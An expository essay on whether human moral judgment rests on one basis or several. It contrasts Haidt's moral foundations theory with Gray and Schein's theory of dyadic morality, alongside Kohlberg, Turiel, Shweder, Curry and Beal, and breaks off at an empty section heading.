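# Is human morality one thing or many? Monist and pluralist theories of moral cognition

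## What it means to call morality one thing or many

Moral monism and moral pluralism are rival views in moral psychology, the study of how people come to judge acts right or wrong. Monists hold that moral judgment reduces to one basic element. The candidate with the most active defenders today is perceived harm, which is harm as the person judging the act sees it, whether or not an observer would agree that the act hurts anyone. Pluralists hold that moral judgment has several basic elements, none of which reduces to another. Many people condemn murder, fraud, desertion, blasphemy and incest, and monists and pluralists disagree about whether these wrongs have anything in common besides being condemned.

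*Moral Monism and Pluralism* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024), a review of the arguments on both sides, dates the open confrontation between monists and pluralists to 2012. That year, the psychologist Kurt Gray and his colleagues claimed in *Psychological Inquiry* that perceived harm explains all of morality, and Jonathan Haidt, the best-known pluralist, replied with his collaborators in the same issue. Before then, monist and pluralist theories had coexisted with little contact.

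### One case and two explanations

The standard test case is a short story about incest from Haidt's (2001) *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*. Julie and Mark, a brother and sister on holiday in France, decide one night to have sex. She is on the pill and he uses a condom. Both enjoy it, they agree never to do it again, and the secret brings them closer. Most people who hear the story say at once that the siblings did wrong, and then start looking for reasons. They mention inbreeding, then remember that the siblings used contraception. They suggest emotional damage, although the story rules it out. Many end up saying something like "I don't know, I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong."

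A pluralist can explain this with purity, the domain of acts that people judge degrading or contaminating, such as incest or eating taboo food. On this account, people have moral intuitions about purity that do not come from concern about harm. The story triggers one of these intuitions directly, usually with a feeling of disgust. People bring up birth defects and hurt feelings afterwards, when they look for a respectable reason, so they keep their verdict even when those reasons are ruled out.

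A monist like Gray suspects that listeners never believed the story's assurances. On this view, they condemn the act because they perceive harm in it, such as a damaged family or future regret. As Zhang and colleagues report the argument, Haidt mistakes objective harm for perceived harm, since a writer can stipulate that nobody suffers but cannot make the audience perceive it that way.

Both explanations predict that people will bring up harm when asked to justify themselves. They differ on whether the perception of harm causes the condemnation or follows it, and people's stated reasons cannot settle that. The speed of the judgment cannot settle it either, because a quick intuition can still be an intuition of harm. Haidt wrote his article against psychologists who thought that conscious reasoning causes moral judgment. He used Julie and Mark to argue that moral judgments come mostly from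 quick intuition, and Gray agrees with him on that.

### Content, mechanism and function

"Morality is one thing" has at least three possible meanings. As a claim about content, it means that all wrongs share some feature, such as having a victim. As a claim about mechanism, it means that one mental process produces all moral judgments. As a claim about function, it means that moral judgment does one job for the people who have it, whatever it condemns and however it works.

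Morality can be one thing or many in its content, its mechanism, or its function. Suppose the people of a village condemn three acts: beating a child, refusing to greet an elder, and eating the meat of a sacred animal. These are three kinds of wrong, so the village's morality is plural in content. A psychologist might still find that the villagers reach all three verdicts by picturing someone who suffers: the child, the slighted elder, or the ancestors whom the meal offends. Their morality would then be single in mechanism. An anthropologist might add that all three rules help the villagers live and work together, which would make it single in function as well. If the forbidden meal simply revolted the villagers and they pictured no victim, their morality would be plural in mechanism, but its content and function would be the same as before.

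The example also shows why content is the hardest of the three to pin down. An outside observer sees three kinds of act, but villagers who picture a victim each time could fairly say they condemn only one kind, harm. Much of the disagreement between Gray and Haidt is about which description should count.

The psychologist Joshua Greene (2018) suggests in *Can We Understand Moral Thinking without Understanding Thinking?* that moral thinking may be unified by its function, as vehicles are. A motorcycle has more in common with a lawn mower than with a sailboat, and a sailboat works rather like a kite, yet motorcycles and sailboats are both vehicles because of what they do. Greene finds nothing in the brain that serves morality alone. The neural pathways used in moral judgment seem to be the ones we use elsewhere to weigh risk against reward, work out who did what to whom, and keep track of what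 other people believe. But the various kinds of moral thinking may share the function of "enabling otherwise selfish individuals to reap the benefits of social existence". Greene puts this conditionally, and one of the works he cites for it is by Haidt, who is a leading pluralist about moral intuitions but here a monist about function.

Schein and Gray (2017), in *The theory of dyadic morality*, also take a mixed position, and their monism is chiefly about mechanism. They reject the idea of separate mental mechanisms for separate kinds of wrong, but they accept a plurality of values because people can perceive harm in very different things.

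Not everyone accepts that moral judgments share even a function. In *Are moral judgments unified?* (2014), Sinnott-Armstrong and Wheatley examined six features that might unite all moral judgments: their content, how they feel from the inside, their force, form, function and underlying brain mechanisms. They concluded that none of the six does so, and recommended that researchers study carefully defined groups of moral judgments instead of moral judgment in general. The anthropologist Clark Barrett is less definite in *Morality* (2026), an entry in an encyclopedia of cognitive science, where he calls it an open question what, if anything, unites judgments of wrongness. He also explains why it is difficult to infer the content of morality from its function. Models of cultural evolution show that a norm can benefit a group and still be arbitrary, like the proper day for a ritual, and people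 often treat such norms as moral, so a single function would be compatible with almost any list of wrongs.

A moral domain is a class of acts or rules that a theory groups together, such as harm, loyalty or property. A module is a mental mechanism specialised for one kind of input, which it processes in its own way. A psychologist can put incest and taboo food together in a purity domain without assuming that anyone has a purity module. *Making Sense of Moral Disagreement*, an essay on the website of the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), makes the same point about politics. American liberals and conservatives hold different moral beliefs about gay marriage or health insurance, but this alone does not show whether they reach those beliefs through different mental mechanisms.

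### From Kohlberg to Shweder

Lawrence Kohlberg, an American developmental psychologist, was the most influential monist of the twentieth century. He gave people moral dilemmas and studied how they reasoned about them. In the best known, a man named Heinz must decide whether to break into a druggist's shop to steal a drug that might save his dying wife. Kohlberg sorted the answers into stages of growing sophistication. At the preconventional level, a child thinks about reward and punishment; at the conventional level, about rules that others set; and at the postconventional level, about principles the person has reasoned out. He thought people advance through the stages as they become better able to see a situation from other people's positions. Zhang and colleagues describe the end point as a thinker committed to fairness and equality, and they class Kohlberg as a monist because he reduced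 morality to reasoning about justice. He had no interest in purity and little in harm. He was also a monist about mechanism. Haidt quotes him as saying that emotions may enter into a moral decision but that the processes that make it moral are cognitive, by which Kohlberg meant conscious thought in words.

Elliot Turiel shifted attention from dilemmas to rules. In a method he developed with Larry Nucci, an interviewer tells a child about someone who breaks a rule, then asks whether the act would be all right if there were no rule and whether people could change the rule. Even young children answer differently for different rules. They treat rules against harm, injustice and the violation of rights as binding everywhere and impossible for anyone to change. They treat other rules as conventions, which are local agreements that could have been different, or as matters of personal choice. On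 Turiel's account, people consider an act's consequences before they decide which sort of rule it breaks. A listener who truly accepted that Julie and Mark hurt nobody, wronged nobody and violated nobody's rights should therefore classify the incest as a matter of convention or personal choice.

Richard Shweder, a cultural anthropologist, thought that such theories wrongly generalized the morality of secular, individualist Westerners to everyone. From fieldwork in India, he and his colleagues distinguished three ethics. The ethic of autonomy protects individuals and centers on harm, rights and justice. The ethic of community upholds institutions and social order and centers on duty, respect and loyalty. The ethic of divinity protects what is sacred in a person and centers on sanctity and sin. Later work by Paul Rozin, Haidt and others paired each ethic with an emotion: anger with autonomy,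 contempt with community, and disgust with divinity. On this account, Julie and Mark violate the ethic of divinity whether or not they use contraception.

Whether Turiel counts as a pluralist depends on how finely one divides moral concerns. Zhang and colleagues list him among the early pluralists because he added the avoidance of harm to Kohlberg's justice. But harm, rights and justice all fall within Shweder's ethic of autonomy, so in Shweder's scheme Turiel recognised only one of three kinds of moral concern. A count of basic elements means little without a criterion for when two elements are the same.

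### Four current theories

Four theories dominate the present discussion. In moral foundations theory, Haidt, Jesse Graham and their collaborators propose that people are born with several moral foundations, which culture can adjust and which underlie different classes of moral intuition. The best established are care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Gray and Chelsea Schein's theory of dyadic morality traces every judgment of wrongness to one template, the moral dyad, in which an intentional agent harms a vulnerable patient. The theory of morality as cooperation, from Oliver Scott Curry and his colleagues, holds that moral rules exist to solve problems of cooperation, and that there are seven kinds of rule because there are seven kinds of problem. The anthropologist Alan Fiske's relational models theory, which he and Tage Rai extended to morality, ties right and wrong to four schemas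 people use to coordinate relationships: communal sharing, authority ranking, equality matching and market pricing.

A theory of morality can be monist in one respect and pluralist in another. Curry's theory is monist about function and pluralist about content. Rai and Fiske likewise propose that morality has one function, maintaining social relationships, and four motives for doing so. Haidt and Gray disagree most sharply about mechanism but agree on much else. According to Zhang and colleagues, Haidt accepts that care is the most central of his foundations, while Gray accepts that moral judgment is intuitive, that it has an innate basis and that culture shapes it.

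### Describing judgments and endorsing them

All of these theories are about the judgments people make, not about whether those judgments are correct. Barrett calls the study of what people consider good or bad descriptive, and the question of what really is good or bad normative. Haidt makes the same distinction in his 2001 article. He writes that his claim that intuition drives moral judgment is descriptive, and he cites evidence that people who follow their moral intuitions often cause poor or even disastrous results in public policy.

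Philosophers also use the labels "monist" and "pluralist", which can be confusing because they apply them to theories of value rather than of moral psychology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* defines the strong form of the philosophical view, foundational pluralism, as the claim that no single value subsumes all the others. This claim doesn't settle how people make moral judgments. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, thought that pleasure was the one ultimate good. A follower of his could fully accept moral foundations theory as psychology and still conclude that people who condemn Julie and Mark are making a mistake. A philosopher who believes in many distinct values could likewise grant that people detect all of them by looking for victims.

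Even major philosophers are hard to classify as monists or pluralists. Zhang and colleagues count Aristotle as a monist because he explained all virtue as a mean between extremes. In *Raskolnikov's Confession*, a dissertation on Dostoevsky and moral psychology, the psychologist Bree Beal (2018) counts him as a pluralist, contrasting his several goods with Bentham's one. Beal then criticizes both monists and pluralists.

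### Beal's objection to counting

Beal (2020), in *What Are the Irreducible Basic Elements of Morality?*, argues that monist and pluralist psychologists are both asking a bad question. They ask how many "irreducible basic elements" it takes to cover all of morality, and they assume that these elements are values or principles. Beal replies that no set of moral values, however large, can explain the breadth of morality, and proposes ontological frames as a more basic starting point.

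Ontology is the study of what there is, and the dissertation applies the term to morality. People have responsibilities because they are a sister, a soldier, a student or a citizen, and they also have responsibilities towards friends, pets, a homeland or a sacred object. An ontological frame is, roughly, a person's working sense of what beings are present, what they are worth and who the person is in relation to them. It shifts with memory, attention, mood and circumstance, and the sense of obligation shifts with it. Beal and Gogia (2021), in *Cognition in moral space*, reduce the idea to a minimal model. In this model, a being counts as a moral subject or object once it passes a subjective "morality threshold", and how people perceive it along a few morally relevant dimensions shapes their judgment. The model treats abstract values such as fairness or loyalty as side-effects of this process.

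One argument for the change is that existing definitions are circular. Beal's dissertation objects that defining moral thinking as thinking about moral values leaves open what makes a value moral. Defining it by its function works no better, because many nonmoral things also help people cooperate. Another argument comes from conflict within a single mind. *The polyphony principle* (Beal, 2022) holds that a person can both approve of and condemn the same act without contradiction, because they can frame the relevant details in more than one way. Someone may be appalled when they see Julie and Mark as brother and sister, then unbothered a moment later when they see them as two consenting adults, without any change in values.

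The objection is a serious problem for any theory that consists only of a list of values, because a person can't follow "be loyal" without knowing who counts as one of their own. It is less serious for claims about mechanism, because something must still lead a judge from the thought "they are siblings" to the verdict "they did wrong", and we don't yet know whether one process does this or several. The dyadic theorists could even claim part of Beal's proposal as their own, since they too begin with how a judge perceives the beings involved, as agents who can intend and patients who can suffer. A model with a few morally relevant dimensions also raises the old question again, of how many there are and whether any of them reduces to another.

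## Moral foundations theory and its case for several innate bases

Moral foundations theory grew out of Jonathan Haidt's attempt to combine Richard Shweder's three ethics with Alan Fiske's four relational models. He had worked with both men, but he could not merge the two schemes neatly. So Haidt and Craig Joseph, who was studying how ideas of virtue differ between cultures, started again and searched more broadly for concerns that turn up in moral codes around the world and that evolutionary theorists could already explain. In *Moral Foundations Theory*, Graham, Haidt and colleagues (2013) compare the result to taste, because cuisines vary enormously but all have to please tongues with the same five kinds of receptor.

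### The four claims

Graham and colleagues sum up the theory in four claims, and they accept that it would have to be abandoned if any of the four were disproved.

Nativism is the claim that the mind has a first draft of morality. By "innate," Graham and colleagues mean organized in advance of experience, which leaves room for learning. They illustrate this with an experiment by Mineka and Cook (1988) on young rhesus monkeys that had shown no fear of snakes. Some of the monkeys watched a video of an adult reacting with fear to a plastic snake, and a single viewing taught them to fear it too. Others watched an adult react with fear to plastic flowers but did not learn to fear them. Monkeys have to learn to fear snakes, but something innate makes that fear easy to learn. Graham and colleagues suspect that children learn vengefulness in the same way, and that they find it much harder to learn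 to love their enemies, even after years of Sunday lessons.

Moral foundations theory also holds that culture shapes how the innate foundations develop. A girl in a traditional Hindu household bows to elders, guests and gods, and as an adult she will start to bow to a respected politician without thinking about it. A girl in a secular American household gets no such practice and may grow up with little sense of how to show deference, even though she started with the same readiness to learn about rank. A culture can also suppress a foundation. Hunter-gatherers are mostly egalitarian, but Graham and colleagues do not conclude that they lack instincts for hierarchy, because hierarchies appear quickly once such groups take up farming.

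Intuitionism, which Haidt illustrated with the story of Julie and Mark, is the claim that intuition comes first and people reason mainly to defend their verdicts to others.

Finally, pluralism holds that there are several foundations because our ancestors faced several recurring social problems. There is no reason to expect evolution to have produced one general solution to all of them, just as it produced no general organ of digestion. This is the one claim of the four that Kurt Gray disputes.

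### Five problems and five foundations

Each foundation is supposed to have evolved in response to certain original triggers. It now responds to other things that resemble them, in the way that a cartoon character with a baby's proportions can arouse tenderness. Graham and colleagues give these examples:

| Foundation | Adaptive problem | Original trigger | Modern trigger | Typical emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
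| Care | Protecting children | Suffering or need in one's own child | Baby seals, cute cartoon characters | Compassion for the victim, anger at the perpetrator |
| Fairness | Gaining from two-way partnerships | Cheating, cooperation, deception | A broken vending machine, marital fidelity | Anger, gratitude, guilt |
| Loyalty | Forming cohesive coalitions | A threat to the group | Sports teams, nations | Group pride, rage at traitors |
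| Authority | Building good relationships within a hierarchy | Signs of high and low rank | Bosses, respected professionals | Respect, fear |
| Purity | Avoiding infectious disease | Waste products, diseased people | Immigration, sex that people regard as deviant | Disgust |

Moral foundations theorists argue that care evolved because mothers who noticed their infants' distress raised more surviving children than mothers who did not. For fairness, they rely on Robert Trivers's model of reciprocal altruism, in which individuals do well by helping those who help them and retaliating against cheats. They trace purity to disgust, which kept human ancestors away from contamination. Those ancestors were exposed to more parasites and pathogens once they came down from the trees, lived in denser groups and ate more meat, some of it scavenged. People later came to feel disgust towards certain kinds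 of conduct as well.

### What counts as a foundation

Critics complained that the list was arbitrary, since Haidt and Joseph had drawn it from only five books and articles. In 2007 the theorists offered a thousand dollars to anyone who could establish a new foundation, or show that they should merge or drop an existing one. Nobody won the full prize, which required both a theoretical argument and evidence, but three entries won half of it, for liberty, efficiency and ownership. Graham and colleagues later published five criteria for a foundation:

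1. People commonly judge third parties by it. They gossip about violations that do not affect them.
2. Violations set off quick, automatic feelings. A photograph or a bumper sticker is enough.
3. It is culturally widespread, though not necessarily universal. Evidence from hunter-gatherers carries extra weight.
4. There is evidence of innate preparedness, from other primates or from young children whom nobody has yet taught.
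5. An evolutionary model explains what advantage it gave to those who had it.

A candidate must also be distinct from the foundations already on the list.

The evidence for innateness is stronger for some of the original five foundations than for others. Infants dislike puppets that harm others, which supports care. They also notice unfair distributions, which supports fairness, but Graham and colleagues call the evidence for fairness in other primates anecdotal and disputed. They knew of no evidence for purity in infants or other primates, and they suggest that it evolved last, perhaps alongside religion in the past one or two hundred thousand years. They also mention "cooties", a children's game about contagion that appears at around seven or eight in several distant cultures without encouragement from adults. The game suggests that purity may be innate, but by that age children have had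 plenty of time to learn from other people.

Ownership is a useful candidate foundation to test. The anthropologist Polly Wiessner nominated it because disputes about property arise everywhere, even among the !Kung hunter-gatherers she studies. People readily condemn thieves who have stolen nothing from them, and a picture of a pickpocket would probably provoke a quick reaction. There is also an evolutionary model in which two animals want the same patch of ground and the latecomer withdraws, so both avoid a damaging fight.

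Innate preparedness is harder to establish. Wiessner pointed to animals that guard territories, but defending one's own territory is different from objecting when someone else is robbed. The philosopher Stephen Butterfill, in lecture slides also titled *Moral Foundations Theory* (2025–26), says that property is a fairly recent cultural invention and that infants arguably have little to do with it. Researchers could test this by checking whether toddlers avoid a puppet that takes another puppet's toy.

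Ownership must also be distinct from fairness, and a defender of the original list could call theft a kind of cheating. To answer this objection, a researcher would need cases where someone violates ownership without being unfair. Suppose someone takes a neighbour's unused tool without asking and leaves twice its price on the bench. If people still condemn this, fairness in exchange does not easily explain why. The case for ownership is still incomplete, but it does not look much weaker than the case for purity.

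### From fairness to equality and proportionality

In 2013 the theorists saw no need for a foundation of equality because they treated it as a special case of reward according to contribution, in which everyone has contributed the same and so should get the same. In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023) replaced fairness with two foundations, equality and proportionality. ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic.) Equality covers intuitions about equal treatment and equal outcomes, and proportionality covers intuitions that people should get what they have earned.

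One might separate equality from proportionality because they can lead to different divisions. If two people pick a hundred apples, one picking eighty and the other twenty, an equal division gives each of them fifty, while a proportional one gives them eighty and twenty. The two principles agree only when the contributions are the same, which is the case the earlier argument relied on. Atari and colleagues add that equality and proportionality are not opposite ends of one scale, because a person can want both to reward merit and to reduce inequality. They were responding to critics who said the theory neglected equality, and to Rai and Fiske, who had already treated the two as separate moral motives.

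Atari and colleagues then apply the five criteria, citing evidence that people react quickly and emotionally to violations of either principle, that both principles are widespread and appear early in childhood, and that other primates show both to some extent. This is a reasonable case that each principle has deep roots, but it does not establish that the roots are separate. To argue that they are, Atari and colleagues rely largely on how people's questionnaire answers cluster.

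The theory's proponents had never defended a fixed number of foundations, so the change from five to six did not trouble them. Graham and colleagues had written, borrowing figures from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, that there might be 74 foundations, or 122, or 27, or perhaps only five, "but certainly more than one". They expect better measurement to change the list, but they think their general picture of evolution already makes it likely that there are several foundations. Atari and colleagues complain that monists give no reason, other than a preference for simple theories, to expect humans to have only one basis for morality.

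A drawback of this position is that evidence against a particular foundation cannot refute pluralism if any number of foundations above one is enough. A critic has to show that all the foundations reduce to the same element, as Gray and Schein try to do with harm.

The new list also complicates an older division of the foundations into two groups. The theorists had called care and fairness "individualizing", because they protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and purity "binding", because they hold groups together. This roughly follows Shweder's division between the ethic of autonomy and his other two ethics. Butterfill's slides now group equality with care, and proportionality with the binding foundations. Atari and colleagues doubt that the older division holds everywhere. Among Americans the two groups of concerns form separate clusters, but in Iran the connections between them are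 much denser.

In *Moral Pluralism*, notes from a course on moral psychology, Butterfill describes a study by van Leeuwen, Park and colleagues (2012) that compared regions with different histories of infectious disease. People in regions with more disease in the past endorsed purity more strongly, but also loyalty and authority. Disease did not predict endorsement of care or fairness. Butterfill considers this consistent with the idea that purity protected people from pathogens. But if purity alone evolved for that purpose, it is surprising that loyalty and authority follow the same pattern. The finding fits the grouping of these three foundations better than it fits that explanation of purity. Perhaps the threat of disease makes people hold more closely to their own group and its rules.

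### Curry's objection to the list

In Behavioral Scientist's *What's Wrong with Moral Foundations Theory*, Oliver Scott Curry mainly objects that the theory's list of foundations was not derived from a theory. Haidt had openly preferred an "ad hoc" approach to one that starts from principles. Curry thinks this predictably produced a list that leaves out some kinds of morality, merges others and includes two that do not belong.

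He says the theory omits altruism towards kin, reciprocal altruism, costly displays such as bravery, and respect for possession. He also says it treats reciprocity and fairness as the same, although they solve different problems. Neighbours who take turns helping with the harvest need reciprocity because each is tempted to accept help without returning it. Fairness applies when people must divide something that already exists, such as an estate of which each heir wants a larger share.

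Curry would remove care because it is too general. People care for relatives, friends and strangers for different reasons, and he thinks a different mechanism evolved for each. He would remove purity because avoiding germs is not a problem of cooperation, any more than avoiding predators is. This point is awkward for Haidt, who defines moral systems by their role in suppressing selfishness and making cooperation possible. Even if disgust evolved to keep people away from bad meat, that doesn't explain why they would condemn what a stranger eats in private.

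The charge of omission is partly a dispute about labels. Graham and colleagues cite kin selection as the evolutionary basis of care and reciprocal altruism as the basis of fairness, so the theory includes both kinds of cooperation, although neither has its own foundation. The theory has no comparable place for bravery or property.

The theorists reply that they never claimed the list was complete. Graham and colleagues compare their task to that of astronomers, who have to decide which of the many objects orbiting the sun are important enough to count as planets. But astronomers found Neptune by using the theory of gravity to calculate where it should be, and Curry wants moral psychologists to be able to do something similar. Atari and colleagues also object that Curry's own list leaves out purity, which people endorse more strongly in less WEIRD societies.

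The five criteria partly answer Curry's objection that the theory cannot correct its own errors, because anyone can nominate property or family duty and check it against the same criteria as care. The criteria help much less with finding candidates. The requirement for an evolutionary model helps most with this, because a researcher could take each known model of cooperation in turn and ask whether people moralise the behaviour it describes, which is more or less Curry's own method.

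They are weakest on his complaints about merging and wrongful inclusion. Distinctness is an extra condition, and Graham and colleagues give no test for it. They used it to exclude equality in 2013, but in 2023 Atari and colleagues accepted equality as a foundation under the same five criteria. The theorists also don't say how many criteria a foundation must meet. Purity stayed on the list without evidence of innate preparedness, so a critic could fairly ask what it would take to remove it.

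### How much "module" commits the theory to

Haidt and his colleagues often call the mechanisms behind the foundations "modules", a word that can mean very different things. In the strong sense, which comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, a module has a fixed place in the brain and is encapsulated, meaning that what a person knows cannot affect how it works. Visual illusions are the usual example of encapsulation, since two lines can still look unequal after you have measured them and found them the same length.

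Moral judgments would be modular in this sense if new information never affected the intuitions behind them. Graham and colleagues describe an experiment by Russell and Giner-Sorolla (2011), who asked people to think of circumstances that would change their opinion of a wrong and then judge it again with those circumstances in mind. Anger at harm and unfairness fell, and people's judgments changed with it, which counts against encapsulation in those two domains. Disgust at impurity did not change. But Hutcherson and Gross (2011) found strong moral disgust at violations outside purity, so disgust does not seem to belong to one domain. Graham and colleagues reject this strong reading of modularity anyway, and write that foundations are "not spots in the brain".

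They prefer a weaker sense of "module", which requires specialisation but not encapsulation or a fixed place in the brain. Following the anthropologist Dan Sperber, they suggest that the innate modules are mainly "learning modules", which produce more specific abilities as a child grows up, such as knowing when to bow. Carruthers, in *Innateness in Mind*, similarly describes contemporary nativism as mainly concerned with learning mechanisms that each serve one domain and have some innate structure and content. It would count against this version if children who had heard equally often about cheating and about breaking some arbitrary rule condemned both just as quickly and strongly, just as monkeys learning to fear flowers as readily as snakes would count against an innate readiness to fear snakes.

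Graham and colleagues also say that readers can accept the theory without accepting modules, provided they accept an innate first draft. This makes the theory easier to defend, but it weakens the disagreement with Gray. Children might be ready from birth to learn rules about loyalty, rank and purity, and still judge every violation by perceiving harm in it. To rule that out, pluralists must also claim that people judge different kinds of violation through separate processes. Graham and colleagues make that stronger claim elsewhere, when they deny that there is a single flash of wrongness and say that cruelty, betrayal and degradation each set off a different reaction.

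## The theory of dyadic morality and its single template of harm

Kurt Gray and Chelsea Schein think people judge cruelty, betrayal and degradation in the same way, by sensing how closely an act matches a single template of harm, rather than having a separate kind of reaction to each. One of their demonstrations uses a made-up verb. When people read "The man intentionally gished the little girl, who cried", most of them judge at once that the man did something immoral. They can't be applying a rule against gishing, so they must be relying on the rest of the sentence, in which a man meant to do something to a little girl and she cried.

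### Harm as the judge perceives it

Schein and Gray define harm as an intentional agent causing damage to a vulnerable patient. The theory is named after this pair, the moral dyad. The definition is narrower than the everyday one because it excludes damage that no agent intended, such as deaths in an earthquake. It is also wider, because the person making the moral judgment may see a god or a company as an agent, and an animal, a soul or a future generation as a patient.

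Harm comes in degrees because its parts, such as the agent's intent and the victim's suffering, also come in degrees. People strongly condemn a company's chief executive who hits a two-year-old across the face, because he plainly knows what he is doing and the child plainly suffers. They hardly blame a one-year-old who squashes an ant, because toddlers plan very little and most people doubt that ants feel much.

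Each part is also a matter of perception. Schein and Gray borrow an example from the writer Jonathan Safran Foer, who interviewed two turkey farmers. One regarded farming as purely economic and saw no harm in keeping birds in tiny cages. The other thought that turkeys had rich mental lives and hated the idea of hurting them. One may be mistaken about turkeys, but we need to know only what each farmer perceives to predict their moral judgments.

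Finally, people perceive harm quickly and cannot easily reason the perception away. Schein and Gray compare this perception to a fear of flying, which often persists even in people who fully accept the safety statistics.

Gray and his colleagues tested whether perceived harm causes condemnation by varying their nonsense sentences and having people judge them under time pressure. Readers condemned John more when he gished Mary than when he merely gished, more when he did it on purpose than by accident, and more when Mary cried than when she laughed. This is good evidence that perceived harm causes condemnation, but it does not settle the dispute between Gray and Haidt, because Haidt accepts this and denies only that harm is the sole cause.

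### What makes an act wrong and not just odd

Schein and Gray argue that moral condemnation requires a norm violation, negative affect (an unpleasant feeling about the act) and perceived harm. A norm violation alone is not enough. Giving a stranger a million dollars violates a norm because it is very unexpected, but people don't condemn it.

Requiring negative affect rules out cases like that one, but it still includes acts that people do not consider immoral. Schein and Gray take an example from the philosopher Shaun Nichols, in which a man in a restaurant spits into his own soup and then eats it. He breaks a norm and disgusts everyone who sees him, but people do not think his act would still be wrong if the restaurant allowed it. Schein and Gray say the act lacks harm. If the man spat into another diner's soup, he would have a victim, and Schein and Gray would expect people to condemn him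 morally.

The three ingredients often occur together, as in a murder, which breaks a norm, upsets people and has an obvious victim. They also affect one another, since a bad feeling about an act makes people more likely to see harm in it. Gray, MacCormack and colleagues (2022) later looked more closely at these feelings in *The Affective Harm Account (AHA) of Moral Judgment*, distinguishing bodily arousal from a person's appraisal of the act, such as a rating of how disgusting it is.

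### From harm to wrongness and back again

Schein and Gray model moral judgment on the way people sort things into ordinary categories. People recognise a robin as a bird faster than they recognise an ostrich as one, because a robin is closer to their template of a bird. Similarly, in a process Schein and Gray call dyadic comparison, someone who notices that an act breaks a norm compares it with the template of an agent damaging a patient. The closer the match, the more quickly and severely they condemn the act.

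Schein and Gray support it with two findings of their own. In a timed task, people took about 600 milliseconds to classify murder and rape as harmful, about 700 for adultery and abuse, about 800 for prostitution and lying, and about 850 for disrespect and gossip. Judgments of immorality followed the same gradient, even after Schein and Gray controlled for how unpleasant the acts were in general. In another study, they asked a hundred people to write down the first morally wrong act that came to mind. More than 90 percent of the answers, such as murder, stealing, adultery and abuse, fitted the dyad.

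The second finding is weaker than it looks. A pluralist would count adultery as disloyalty and stealing as unfairness, and would take the same answers as a sign that several foundations come readily to mind. Schein and Gray can count both acts as harm because both have victims, but this does not show that people condemn them for that reason alone.

Dyadic completion runs in the opposite direction, from wrongness to harm. Once people have judged an act wrong, they tend to fill in the missing part of the dyad. If they see a wrongdoer but no victim, they find a victim. If they see suffering but no culprit, as after a natural disaster, they may blame God or a corporation. They also fill in causal links. In a study by the psychologist Mark Alicke, people held a driver more responsible for a crash if he had been rushing home to hide cocaine than if he had an innocent reason for rushing home.

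Comparison and completion together form what Schein and Gray call the dyadic loop. An act that seems somewhat harmful comes to seem somewhat wrong, which makes it seem more harmful, and so on. They say the two processes run in parallel, with each judgment continually adjusting the other.

The loop also lets Schein and Gray explain wrongs that children learn from authority. Joshua Rottman and colleagues taught seven-year-olds about arbitrary acts, such as people covering their heads with sticks. Children who heard that an act was harmful judged it immoral, and still did so three months later. Those who heard only that an act was "just wrong" began to associate it with harm anyway. Schein and Gray conclude that harm entrenches a rule however the child learned it. But they have to accept that a child can begin to condemn something on a parent's word, before perceiving any harm in it.

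### One burning flag and two sets of victims

Suppose a man burns the national flag at a demonstration while Ellen and Sam watch. Ellen's brother died in the army. She notices that the man has broken a norm, and she feels angry. He clearly means to do it, and she thinks of the bereaved families who will see the pictures. The act matches the template fairly well, so she judges it wrong. Completion then brings further victims to mind, such as children who will learn to despise their country and soldiers who will fight with less support at home. The act now seems worse to her.

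Sam sees the same broken norm and feels a little uneasy, but he sees only a piece of burning cloth. When the police drag the demonstrator away, he sees an agent and a patient, and he condemns the arrest. He then imagines other people who will be too frightened to protest, which makes the arrest seem even more wrong. By evening Ellen and Sam disagree more than they did at noon, although the same process produced both their judgments.

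Schein and Gray predict that an act becomes a moral issue more easily than it stops being one, and Ellen's case illustrates why. If a friend told her the families did not mind, she would still worry about the children and the soldiers.

A pluralist such as Haidt could accept nearly all of this story, but he would say that Ellen first condemned the man out of loyalty and then thought of the families.

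### How loyalty and purity become kinds of harm

Haidt and his collaborators have accused Gray of denying that cultures hold different values. Schein and Gray reply that they accept any number of values, but that a value is not automatically a moral one. Many people value punctuality, for example. Someone who is late for a job interview is foolish, while a father who is late for his daughter's wedding has wronged her. Schein and Gray explain the difference by harm, arguing that people moralise a value to the extent that they perceive harm when somebody violates it.

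In the theory of dyadic morality, values connect with harm in two ways. One is transformation, in which a culture puts an unfamiliar agent, patient or kind of damage into the template. Richard Shweder found that Brahmans in India thought it deeply immoral for an eldest son to eat chicken after his father's funeral. They believed that the son had to eat vegetarian food to clear away his father's "death pollution", and that eating chicken would condemn his father's soul to suffer. To an outsider, this looks like a purity rule with no victim.

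The other way is through what Schein and Gray call an intermediary, where people treat the value itself as vulnerable. One of Shweder's informants said that a widow who ate "hot" food would offend her dead husband's spirit, and would also lose her sanctity and suffer as a result. In that second claim, the widow suffers because she has damaged her purity. Loyalty could work the same way. If the man in the demonstration had burned his flag alone at home, no bereaved family would have known, but Ellen might still feel that he had damaged the country, or loyalty itself. Schein and Gray acknowledged in 2017 that nobody had tested this idea, and suggested checking whether conservatives intuitively perceive harm when someone violates loyalty.

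The parts of the template can vary and combine in many ways. In Schein and Gray's hypothetical example, five kinds of agent, twenty kinds of damaging act and fifteen kinds of patient would produce 5 × 20 × 15 = 1,500 varieties of moral judgment. They note that the parts are not fully independent, because some acts fit some patients better than others (a soul is more readily defiled than hit). They compare Haidt's five foundations to genres of music, which are useful for sorting songs but do not explain how people hear them. *Problem of Purity*, a later review from Gray's group, questions whether purity is even a coherent category. It treats "purity" as a name for a mixed set of ideas whose common feature is that they contrast with obvious harm between people.

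This combination of monism about mechanism and pluralism about content is called "dyadic pluralism". When Walter Sinnott-Armstrong suggested that Gray had simply replaced five modules with one, Schein and Gray answered that people put the template together from general abilities to perceive intention, causation and suffering, not from a special module for harm. They call this view constructionism and compare it to baking, in which much the same ingredients can make different things, such as scones and pancakes.

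Gray and Pratt (2025) restate the position in *Morality in our Mind and Across Cultures and Politics*, published in the *Annual Review of Psychology*. They say that moral judgments differ across cultures and politics but share a common theme, perceptions of harm. People construct these perceptions from universal elements within a particular culture, so one moral mind can produce many values. Gray and Pratt add that people on opposite sides of a moral divide can sometimes narrow it by telling each other stories of harm. In recent work on politics, Gray's group studies whom people regard as especially vulnerable. Womick, Kubin and colleagues report twelve studies of this question in *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims*.

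### The strong claim and the weak claim

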